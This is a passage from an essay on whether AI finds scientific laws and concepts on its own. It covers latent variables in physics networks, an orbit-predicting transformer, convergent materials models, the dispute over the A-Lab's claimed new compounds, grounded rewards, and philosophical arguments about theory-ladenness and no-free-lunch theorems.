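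Columbia Engineering reported the work under the headline "Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics". Two of the four variables the program found for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of its arms. The other two matched nothing the researchers tried, including velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Columbia Engineering concludes from this that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

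This is true, but it is less exciting than it sounds, because unfamiliar variables can contain the same information as familiar ones. We can describe a single pendulum by its angle θ and angular velocity ω, or by a = θ + ω and b = θ − ω. The two pairs contain the same information, because θ = (a + b)/2 and ω = (a − b)/2, but a physicist who saw only a would not recognise it. A neural network can combine and transform variables in far more complicated ways, and nothing in this training favours the versions that people use.

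Chen and colleagues' results suggest that much of the strangeness comes from this kind of mixing. They trained another network to work out the familiar quantities from all four variables together, using known answers for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for the angles of the arms, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. So the four variables jointly contained much of the standard description, though the network recovered the velocities only roughly.

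### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict very well and then tested whether it had learned the law behind its data. The network was a transformer, the kind used in chatbots, with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of 1,000 positions, to predict the next position. The simulation used Newton's laws, so the researchers knew which law had generated the data.

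The predictions were excellent, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems that the network had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

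F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). In another it found F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

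The comparison model had an unfair advantage because the transformer had to guess the planets' masses, and the force on a planet is proportional to its mass. The orbits contained almost no information about these masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, for the same reason that heavy and light balls fall at the same rate, and Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other. But having to guess the masses can't explain the formulas. A network that had learned the law should still have made the force weaken with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas do not include the distance.

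The format of the data may also have hidden the law. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide. For a planet as far from the Sun as the Earth, gravity changes the distance covered from one week to the next by about the width of one bin. At five times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the change is a twenty-fifth as large, so the network would have to combine many readings to detect it. The researchers also tried exact coordinates, but the bins worked better.

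The more basic reason is probably that the training goal did not require a law of gravity. Each simulated planet repeats the same ellipse, so a network can predict its next position from the shape and timing of the orbit, much as Kepler did before Newton. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They had networks trained on lists of moves reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong but frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the real board, which suggests the networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

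Djajadikerta writes that the orbit model "acquired no representation of gravity", a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task, not everything it stores. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), examines why gravity failed to emerge. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravitation from orbits.

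### From a useful variable to a concept

These results bear on a commercial claim. The company Archetype AI says that its model Newton learns physical behaviour from sensor signals without built-in physical laws. Even if its designers put no laws into the network, other people put laws into the sensors. An accelerometer typically contains a small mass on a spring, and it works out the acceleration from how far the mass moves. If the spring has stiffness k, the mass is m and the shift is x, then

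a = kx/m.

Accelerometer readings rely on the law of springs and Newton's second law, so a model that learns from them uses numbers that already depend on Newtonian mechanics.

"Learns physical behaviour" could also mean either that the model forecasts signals well or that it has learned something more general about how physical systems work. The orbit transformer had no built-in laws either, and it forecast almost perfectly, but its extrapolations did not follow Newton's law. To support the second meaning, Archetype could run the same kind of test by giving its model a few examples of a quantity such as energy in one machine and checking whether the model then gets the energy right in a different one.

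A concept that people can adopt has to meet a higher standard than a useful latent variable. It should stay the same when the program is restarted, and people should be able to calculate it in new situations and combine it with what they already know. Chen and colleagues' unexplained variables change when the program is restarted. SciNet comes closer. When Iten and colleagues allowed it a single latent variable in a test with two colliding particles, that variable tracked the total angular momentum. They recognised it because physicists already had the concept. Otherwise, they would have had to find the formula for the variable and then notice that the same quantity is useful for planets and spinning tops. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that getting human insight from an entirely new representation remains difficult.

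One way around the difficulty is to have the program write down its concepts. *AI-Newton* (2025), which is unrelated to Archetype's model, presents a system that runs simulated experiments and records concepts and laws as explicit expressions in a formal language. The system defines quantities such as mass and energy on its own, and its general laws include the conservation of energy and Newton's second law. People can read and reuse these expressions, but the system can only find concepts that can be expressed in the language people designed for it. These examples were also already in textbooks.

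### Do scientific models converge on the same picture?

If many different networks developed similar internal representations, it would be harder to dismiss those representations as an accident of one training run. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, looked for such similarity in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They gave the models the same structures and compared the resulting representations, mainly by checking whether structures that are close together in one model are also close together in another. This comparison does not require any single variable to match, so it avoids the problem of mixed variables.

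Materials models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to that of the best model, UMA Medium. Models that read a molecule as a line of text also had representations somewhat similar to those of models that receive the positions of its atoms, and the similarity between protein sequence and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

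The obvious rival explanation is that the models learned from the same human-made data. Most of the models that take atomic positions learned energies and forces from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Edamadaka and colleagues list the density functional method behind the training data for 34 models, and for 30 of them it is PBE, with one of two sets of settings. If PBE gives wrong values for a material, those models will tend to make similar errors. UMA Medium and many of the other models also trained on OMat24, the collection of materials that the researchers used to measure improvement. A model could therefore have moved closer to UMA Medium partly because both had learned from OMat24.

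Several of the paper's results support this explanation. For familiar kinds of material, two models with different architectures trained on the same data were more alike than two with the same architecture trained on different data. MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules with a different approximation, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a representation that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they note that it does worse on a broader test. But its different training data could also explain the mismatch.

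For unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models also became very similar, but they predicted badly and left out much of the same information. Their agreement there reflected what they had all failed to learn.

The best evidence for a shared world is the agreement between text-based and atomic models, because the text-based ones did not learn from calculated energies. But their text is chemical notation, which already specifies which atoms are bonded. Those bonds largely determine the shapes of the test molecules, whose atoms sit close to their lowest-energy positions. Both kinds of model might also represent molecules as similar simply because they contain the same elements. Researchers could check this by measuring how much agreement remains among molecules with exactly the same atoms.

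Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several architectures from scratch on one set of structures, using energies from two methods that disagree about certain materials. If the shared world matters more, models trained on different methods should become almost as similar as models trained on the same one. If the data matter more, a gap should remain, and be widest for the materials on which the methods disagree. They could also plant a false pattern, for example by raising the energy of every structure with iron and oxygen close together. If all the architectures then converged on a representation that included the false pattern, their agreement would be evidence about the dataset rather than about matter.

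A more ambitious version would use measurements instead of calculations. One group of models could learn from X-ray diffraction and another from the heat that materials give off when they form, with no data processing in common. Close agreement between the two groups would be much better evidence that they had found something real. Ian Hacking trusted the dots that appeared under two different kinds of microscope for the same reason.

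## Automated laboratories that choose their own experiments

A network trained on a fixed dataset can learn only from measurements that have already been taken. One reply to the objection is to let the AI run its own experiments. Companies including Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building automated laboratories for this purpose.

Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded Periodic Labs in 2025. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, its stated goal is to discover a high-temperature superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance and needs less cooling than most superconductors. It launched with $300 million from investors listed in SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). The founders argue that leading models have used up the internet's text. In a statement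 quoted in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025), the company says that autonomous laboratories "generate valuable negative results which are seldom published". a16z, one of its investors, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that published figures for the heat released when compounds form are too noisy to train a good model.

The point about negative results is a good one, because journals mostly publish what worked, much as Millikan published the oil drops that agreed with each other. A laboratory that records every attempt avoids this kind of selection. But these statements describe plans, not results, and they don't cover who decides which quantities the laboratory measures. The A-Lab in Berkeley, an earlier automated laboratory that Cubuk worked on, provides evidence on that question because outside chemists have examined its results compound by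 compound.

### How people define a grounded reward

An automated laboratory also needs a goal. Silver and Sutton call the measured rewards they favour "grounded rewards", and these can include people's reports. If a user eats a cake and says it was tasty, that counts as a grounded reward for the system that wrote the recipe. In a footnote, they write that "experience and human data are not exact opposites", and give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

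"Grounded" therefore means that the reward depends on what happened after the system acted. Such a reward can still depend on human concepts, and the examples given vary a lot in how much they do.

Carbon dioxide levels depend least on human definitions, because the share of carbon dioxide molecules in a sample of air is the same whatever anyone thinks about it. But people chose that gas to stand for global warming, and an agent could earn the reward while methane, another greenhouse gas, increased.

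Tensile strength involves a convention. Engineers take the largest force a bar withstands and divide it by the bar's original cross-section:

σ = F / A₀.

A bar with a cross-section of 10 square millimetres that withstands at most 5,000 newtons has a tensile strength of 500 megapascals, which by convention is calculated from the original area. If the bar has thinned to 8 square millimetres at that load, the actual stress is 625 megapascals. The convention does little harm because anyone who knows both areas can convert one figure into the other. A bigger problem is that Silver and Sutton suggest taking the measurement from "a materials simulator". The simulator's makers built existing theory into it, so an agent rewarded this way would find materials that are strong according to that theory, even where the theory is wrong.

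Profit depends on accounting rules. If a firm buys a machine for $1 million and spreads the cost evenly over five years, it reports $100,000 a year less profit during those years than if it spreads the cost over ten. Exam results depend even more on human judgement, because examiners decide what to ask and which answers are right. A student's Spanish result measures a consequence of the tutoring, but against a standard that experts set in advance. This is close to the kind of expert judgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace.

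A system with a human-defined reward can still make discoveries. People decided what counts as winning at chess, and AlphaZero found new ways to win. But the reward limits discovery when a finding doesn't raise the score. For example, a system rewarded only for making a chosen compound gets no reward for detecting that a failed sample conducts electricity unusually well.

Silver and Sutton's partial answer is to let the reward change. A second neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter. The user's satisfaction would help adjust that network. This is a sensible way to keep a system useful, but it makes human approval the final goal. Although users would at least be judging results rather than proposals, those who don't see a discovery's value might adjust the reward so that the system stops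 pursuing it.

### How the A-Lab chose its targets and recipes

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and takes X-ray patterns of the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days.

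The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. To judge whether a compound is stable, they compared its calculated energy with that of the best alternative arrangement of the same atoms:

ΔE = E_target − min Σ xᵢEᵢ.

Here each E is an energy per atom and xᵢ is the share of the atoms that would end up in compound i. The minimum is over all mixtures of other compounds with the same overall composition. If ΔE is negative, the target should not break down into anything else. The researchers also accepted targets with a ΔE of up to 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. But calculated energies of this kind are typically wrong by tens of meV per atom, according to Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*.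 The calculations therefore could not support such a fine cut-off. The A-Lab's successes also showed no clear relation to ΔE.

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes further filters. The researchers left out rare, toxic and radioactive elements, and kept only families of compounds that were practical to handle, such as oxides and phosphates. They also excluded compounds that would need atoms in uncommon charge states, such as cobalt with a charge of +4. Most of these rules are practical, but the last one removed compounds because they seemed unusual by the standards of existing chemistry.

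The most important assumption was that every compound is an ordered crystal, in which each element has its own set of positions. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share a set of positions more or less at random. The usual calculations can't put three quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom in one place, so the Materials Project database lists every compound as ordered.

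Within these limits, the laboratory chose experiments well. Models trained on 33,343 published procedures suggested up to five recipes for each target. If none gave a product that was more than half target, a second program chose different ingredients based on the reactions already observed. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, formed two intermediate compounds that left only 8 meV per atom to drive the final step. The second program then found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. Overall, it improved the yield for nine targets, six of which the first recipes had failed to produce at all. By the corrected count, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and about 70% of them failed, leaving roughly 250 recorded failures, the kind of data that Periodic wants.

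### What the A-Lab's software could identify

The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in all directions, so it produces a row of peaks at different angles rather than the separate spots a single crystal produces.

Szymanski and colleagues trained a separate neural network to identify the peaks for each target. They took known structures containing the target's elements from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), added the target's calculated structure, and simulated 200 patterns for each structure, with variations such as strain and impurities. To analyze a real pattern, they ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections removed. They took the most frequent result as the answer and the share of runs that agreed on it as the confidence score.

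The network could only output structures from this list. A confidence of 95% meant that 95 of the 100 runs agreed, which could happen even if the right structure was not on the list.

Another program then adjusted the chosen structures to match the measured pattern as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. When the match was poor, people took over. If they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target. They still counted the synthesis as a success if this version had the same basic structure and composition as the target.

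### The dispute over the new compounds

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 compounds the Berkeley team claimed, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 cases the team had classed as full successes, and some compounds had more than one.

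| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern was too poor to be meaningful | 18 |
| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they reached these conclusions. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, with the two metals sharing positions. The spacing of the atoms in such a mixture changes almost in step with its composition:

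a = x·a_MgO + (1 − x)·a_NiO,

where x is magnesium's share of the metal atoms. The spacing is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide and 4.203 Å in the A-Lab's structure, so

x = (4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.74.

Three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom would give a magnesium fraction of 0.75. The sample therefore had the right composition, but it was almost certainly a familiar mixture. The structure that the Berkeley team had fitted to it was also disordered, but they counted it as the target. This was a concept limit, because the X-ray pattern contained the evidence, but the team's definition of success did not distinguish a disordered structure from the ordered one in the database.

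In the 1980s, chemists had already described disordered forms of five compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal. In one of them, the third metal was tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51. X-rays scatter off electrons, so the pattern looks nearly the same whether the tin and antimony are ordered or mixed. No software could have told the two arrangements apart from that pattern alone.

Leeman and colleagues argue that there is no reason to claim a new compound when known ones explain the pattern equally well. That is a good rule for deciding what to claim, but it doesn't prove the tin and antimony were mixed. The team also had to recover the X-ray data from published graphs, and does not claim its own fits are definitive.

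Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. In remarks quoted by Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the software had wrongly classified each change in composition as a new compound because it did not allow for elements sharing positions.

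The team published an *Author Correction* in January 2026 (date from Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). The correction says the team had meant that the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The original paper had said that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The correction also removes one compound that was in the training data by mistake and reclassifies four as inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57. Reviewers for *Nature*, which published the paper, checked the new analysis.

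The two sides now disagree less than readers of the headlines might think. The A-Lab may well have made most of the materials it aimed for if a disordered version of a target counts as a success, but it probably discovered very little if those materials would be new only with the predicted order. The two sides still disagree about the quality of the fits. Leeman and colleagues call 18 of them meaningless, while the Berkeley team says it can fit each of its 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target.

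Silver and Sutton could fairly cite one of the failures in support of their view. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. According to the database's calculations, LaMnO₃ should be highly unstable, at 120 meV per atom above the best alternative, but chemists make it routinely. The experiments exposed an error in the theory used to select the target. Human researchers recognised the error and suggested possible causes, such as the way manganese atoms distort the crystal around them.

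### Disorder in later predictions

Disorder has also caused trouble outside the A-Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 predicted compounds from three databases by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. It used a stricter standard than the A-Lab's and found three new compounds with an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. A fourth, YCoSi₃, formed a previously unreported ordered structure instead of the predicted one. Ten others formed disordered relatives of the predicted structures. Another study, summarised by the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery*, found signs of disorder in over 80% of the predicted materials in one dataset.

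Di Gianluca and colleagues also found that YSnCu, which the Materials Project labels "theoretical", was already in the ICSD. The A-Lab's researchers had started their search with the same label. They also checked their candidates against a handbook and thousands of papers, but a learner that relied on the label alone would mistake known materials for new ones wherever the database's records were incomplete.

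Success rates vary widely between studies. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in the right ordered form, and another that tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. The successful team kept to a family of compounds that chemists already understood well, which may partly explain the difference.

An automated system can be warned about disorder. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely two elements are to share positions. It gave better than even odds for most of the ten disordered compounds but only about one in five for the three new ones.

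Pires and colleagues took a different approach. They gave a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5, access to a database of about 15 million calculations, several prediction models and the scientific literature, then asked it for a solar cell material that nobody had tried. It first chose SrSnS₂, but the best reaction for making it releases only 6 meV per atom. The agent rejected it because random mixing of the strontium and tin would matter more than that at furnace temperatures. We can check this with a rough calculation. Half of the atoms in SrSnS₂ are metals, so completely random mixing lowers the free energy per atom by

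½kT ln 2,

where k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 K, kT is about 86 meV, so mixing is worth about 30 meV per atom, five times what the reaction releases. The product would probably be a disordered alloy.

This fits poorly with Silver and Sutton's view that human knowledge holds AI back. The agent avoided the A-Lab's mistake by using textbook thermodynamics, which a language model can learn from human writing. The database's energies are for ordered crystals at absolute zero, where mixing has no effect on the free energy. However, Pires and colleagues present single runs, and nobody has yet tested the agent's synthesis plans in a laboratory. As they write of materials science, "there is no proof assistant here", so someone has to make the material to verify a recipe, whereas a computer can check each step of a formal proof.

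The same paper has another example of useful human knowledge that the calculated energies leave out. Ranking possible reactions by how much energy they release did worse than chance at picking the ingredients that chemists use. The reactions that release the most energy often need substances that nobody would handle in air.

### Choosing an experiment and inventing a measurement

The A-Lab chose its ingredients and temperatures, but it worked with the four furnaces and one X-ray diffractometer that people had installed. Its program could not grind up a product and reheat it to finish an incomplete reaction. The researchers did this by hand and reported two more successes, one of them the disputed Mg₃NiO₄. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories. This would expand what such a system can measure, but people would still choose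 the instruments. Silver and Sutton's examples, such as remotely operating a telescope or monitoring environmental sensors, also use existing equipment.

Choosing experiments on existing equipment can still provide some information that earlier data lacks. The macaque researcher's equipment missed sex between females because of when it started recording. An agent that controlled when recording started could have fixed that, but it still could not have recorded anything the sensors didn't respond to.

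Inventing a measurement would be a bigger step, and disorder is a good example of what it would involve. The A-Lab asked whether a sample was the target or not, but order comes in degrees. Crystallographers measure it with a number such as

S = (p − x) / (1 − x),

where p is the share of an element's predicted positions that it actually fills, and x is the share it would fill if the atoms were mixed at random. S is 1 for perfect order and 0 for complete disorder. Di Gianluca and colleagues give a value of 0.7 for YAl₃Cu₂. Aluminium makes up three fifths of the aluminium and copper atoms, so by this definition it fills about 88% of its predicted positions, compared with the 60% expected from chance.

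To come up with S on its own, an automated laboratory would first need a reason to think that something was missing, such as two samples with the same composition that conduct electricity differently. Then it would have to guess that a hidden quantity explained the difference and find a way to measure it. Regnault did something similar when he found that his mercury thermometers disagreed and traced the problem to the glass. AI-Newton did part of this, but only with simulated experiments and in a language its designers had supplied.

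Researchers could test this by giving an automated laboratory a diffractometer and an electrical resistance meter, and removing every mention of atomic disorder from its database and training text. They would also have to reward it for predicting the resistance of new samples, since rewarding it only for making its targets would give it no incentive to investigate the difference. The laboratory could then cool samples of one alloy at different speeds, which often changes how well the atoms are ordered. If it introduced a number that tracked S and used it to predict the resistance of a different alloy, it would have found a concept that the researchers had withheld from it.

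## Whether machine learning needs human theory to learn from data

An automated laboratory that discovered atomic disorder on its own would still start with a learning method that people designed, even if its records were complete and unlabeled. Philosophers disagree about whether such a method must contain any knowledge of the subject scientists use it to study.

The view that machine learning doesn't need human theory is older than deep learning. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, published an article called "The End of Theory", which claimed that with enough data, researchers can do without theory. In 1985, the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin had already complained that researchers expected much the same from regression and from principal component analysis, which summarises many variables in a few. A 2019 report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing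 Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as a search for patterns that ignores where the data came from and what people already know about the system. In a 2022 survey, one scientist said that "the data, so to say, dictates you what hypothesis you can find."

Andrews, who collects these examples, calls the outlook behind them the theory-free ideal. Under this ideal, scientists should minimise or even eliminate the role of theory in their research. A more modest view, which Andrews finds reasonable, is that scientists shouldn't let their theories decide the answer in advance.

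Some philosophers agree that machine learning works without theory but see this as a weakness. Florian Boge argues that a computer simulation begins with a conception of the thing it simulates, whereas deep learning begins only with a conception of the data. For this reason, he thinks deep learning gives little understanding of how things work. Mieke Boon concludes that machine learning cannot replace real science. Andrews thinks both enthusiasts and critics are describing either a straw man or machine learning gone wrong.

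### Why induction needs more than data

Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include knowledge of a field and any conception of the thing under study. The argument that machine learning needs theory begins with David Hume. Past sunrises do not guarantee another one. To predict tomorrow's, we have to assume something more, such as that nature will keep behaving as it has. We also need a concept of a sunrise to count our experiences as instances of the same thing. Machine learning extends patterns from a training set to new cases, so it is a form of induction and needs background assumptions too.

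The philosopher John Norton argues that there is no general rule for which inductions are safe, because that depends on facts about each subject. For example, we can estimate the melting point of all lead from one pure sample, but we learn little about other people's heights by measuring one person.

Data are representations of a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Before anyone records a quantity, someone has to decide whether it comes in categories, ranks or amounts. Physicists cool some instruments because they already know that heat would add noise to the readings. The resulting numbers refer to something in the world only because people interpret them that way, and Andrews thinks the same is true of the weights a neural network derives from them.

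In *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2024) argue that data and theory are closer than Bogen and Woodward suggest, because researchers routinely infer models from data and these models can sometimes serve as theories. If they are right, machine learning might produce theory, but this would not show that it can start without any.

Andrews's last step is a formal argument from what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, they show that no learning method beats the others when we average performance over every possible pattern in the world. Andrews concludes that a learner needs assumptions as well as data, such as a prior choice of which kinds of pattern to consider.

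We could avoid this conclusion by revising our idea of induction. Andrews advises against that because, in practice, researchers who think their methods are free of theory do worse science.

### Flattening gene expression into two dimensions

The evidence for that claim is a contrast between AlphaFold, whose designers drew on biology throughout, and a popular way of mapping cells. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. They usually compress these measurements to tens of dimensions with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar cells close together. They look for types of cell in the resulting plot. Supporters recommend the procedure because it is driven by data and involves little human input.

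Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the standard procedure for mapping cells in 2021. Nobody knows the correct map for real cells, so in one test they started with a simple shape in many dimensions and used UMAP to flatten it. Andrews reports that the original shape could not be worked out from the plot, which also showed groups that were not in the shape. Together, their tests indicated that the standard procedure preserves neither the small-scale nor the large-scale structure of the data. They also found that biologists had drawn mistaken or conflicting conclusions from such plots.

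Simple geometry shows that some distortion is unavoidable. On a flat page, no more than three points can all be the same distance from each other. If four types of cell are all equally different, the best a plot can do is to put them at the corners of a square, where the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. With N equally different cells, let d be the distance between the closest two on the plot and D the distance between the farthest two. Each cell needs a circle of diameter d to itself, so

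D/d ≥ √N − 1.

With 100 such cells, at least one pair must appear nine times as far apart as another, even though all the pairs are equally different.

Chari and Pachter recommend deciding in advance which features of the data a plot should preserve. Biologists would then have to say what makes two cells similar, a choice that is implicit in the standard procedure. Goddard and colleagues (2018) found a comparable problem in neuroscience, where similar methods failed to recover basic features of how the brain represents images, even when researchers already knew those features.

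This is good evidence that hidden choices can mislead people who think they have made none, but weaker evidence that a learner needs human theory. The maps have two dimensions because people can't look at a plot with fifty axes, and a program that grouped the cells without flattening the data would avoid this distortion. The contrast with AlphaFold doesn't isolate the effect of theory either, because AlphaFold's designers had a large archive of known structures for training and testing, while the biologists had no answers to check their maps against.

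### Building a model without knowing the subject

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026), in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, reach a very different conclusion, partly because they define "theory" more narrowly. They mean domain theory, which includes the laws, models, vocabulary and background assumptions of the science in which people apply a machine learning model, but not the mathematics of learning. They agree that scientists need domain theory to use a machine learning model, but think that people can build one without it.

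They call a step in building a model theory-indifferent if nobody has to refer to domain theory to carry it out. People may still choose to use domain theory at that step. A standard model of epidemics shows what it is like for a model to depend on domain theory:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, R the number who have recovered or died, and N the whole population. The infection rate is β and the removal rate is γ. To write these equations, someone had to know that infected people pass the disease on and assume that those who recover become immune. Data are needed only to estimate β and γ.

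The usual method of training a neural network, by contrast, is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. It works the same way whether the network is predicting cancer or financial risk. Somebody has to choose the network's overall design, but Termine and colleagues argue that they can base this choice on the format of the data alone. For example, engineers often use convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences. They can also let another algorithm choose the design.

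The same paper gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The engineer could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. By contrast, researchers who adapted the epidemic model to finance first had to assume that risk spreads between financial firms much as disease spreads between people.

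Termine and colleagues also describe a trend towards machine learning needing less domain theory. In psychiatric brain imaging, researchers used to choose which features to extract from a scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, because they knew these were relevant to certain disorders. Convolutional networks can learn their own features from the pixels. AlphaFold is an exception because it relies on domain theory, but they reply that this shows only that such theory can help, not that building a model requires it.

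Models can still contain domain theory that their builders never used. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection. For instance, the people who maintain biological databases classify data in biologists' terms, and a model trained on such a database inherits those classifications. Termine and colleagues describe infection as a weak form of theory-ladenness in their published abstract. In the fuller 2025 draft, they call it "asymptomatic" because it plays no role in how people build the model.

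Data preparation can still affect what the model finds, as when the A-Lab's software could identify only the structures on its list. Termine and colleagues leave data preparation out of model building partly because different people usually do it and one dataset can serve many models. This describes the division of labour well, but a model is limited by its data, whoever prepared them. Their engineer may not need to know any anatomy, but somebody has to decide whether the network should predict a radiologist's grade or a patient's pain. In Emma Pierson's study, predicting pain revealed information that the grade had missed.

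Wolfgang Pietsch (2015), whom Termine and colleagues discuss in a 2024 draft, takes a position between these two by distinguishing external from internal theory-ladenness. He thinks machine learning is externally theory-laden because researchers have to choose variables relevant to their question. It can still be internally free of theory because they don't have to assume which variables cause which, or what form the relationship takes. William Farr made an external choice when he listed the elevation and water supply of London's districts. The form of his elevation law was an internal assumption, which someone training a flexible network on his table would not need.

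Hansen and Quinon (2023) are closer to Andrews. They argue that expert knowledge is involved in generating the data, formulating the problem, evaluating the algorithm and even designing the network. Termine and colleagues object that this argument often conflates two kinds of expertise, since an engineer may know a lot about networks but nothing about the disease being studied.

### Five answers seen and three to guess

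The no-free-lunch result bears directly on Pietsch's idea of internal freedom from theory. A small example is enough to show how it works. Suppose each input is a string of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs, and some unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each. The learner sees five of the answers:

000 → 0, 001 → 0, 010 → 0, 100 → 1, 101 → 1.

The learner has to guess the answers for 011, 110 and 111. Each could be 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to complete the rule. Every answer so far matches the first bit of the input, so a sensible learner guesses 0, 1, 1, while a perverse one guesses the opposite, 1, 0, 0.

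| True answers for 011, 110 and 111 | Sensible learner's errors | Perverse learner's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other learner has the same average. For each unseen input, the answer is 0 in half of the completions and 1 in the other half, so any guess is wrong in half of them. Three guesses therefore average 3 × ½ = 1.5 errors.

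This average treats all eight completions as equally likely, as if a coin toss had decided each answer. If that were true, nobody could learn anything about the other three answers from the five known ones. Andrews notes that this uniformity assumption is, in a sense, the opposite of Hume's uniformity of nature, the idea that the world has a regular structure. The result shows that a learner can do better than chance only if the world has regularities and the learner's preferences suit them. It gives no reason to think the real world is like a series of coin tosses.

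Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of coin tosses and a 50% chance that the rule uses at most one bit. There are eight such rules. Two always give the same answer, three copy one of the bits and three reverse one. If these are equally likely, the chance that someone chose the rule "copy the first bit" is ½ × ⅛ = 1/16. The chance that coin tosses produced the five answers we saw is ½ × 1/32 = 1/64. None of the other seven rules fits, so copying the first bit is now four times as likely as coin tosses, which gives it a probability of 4/5. The sensible learner can expect

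(4/5 × 0) + (1/5 × 1.5) = 0.3 errors,

and the perverse learner can expect

(4/5 × 3) + (1/5 × 1.5) = 2.7 errors.

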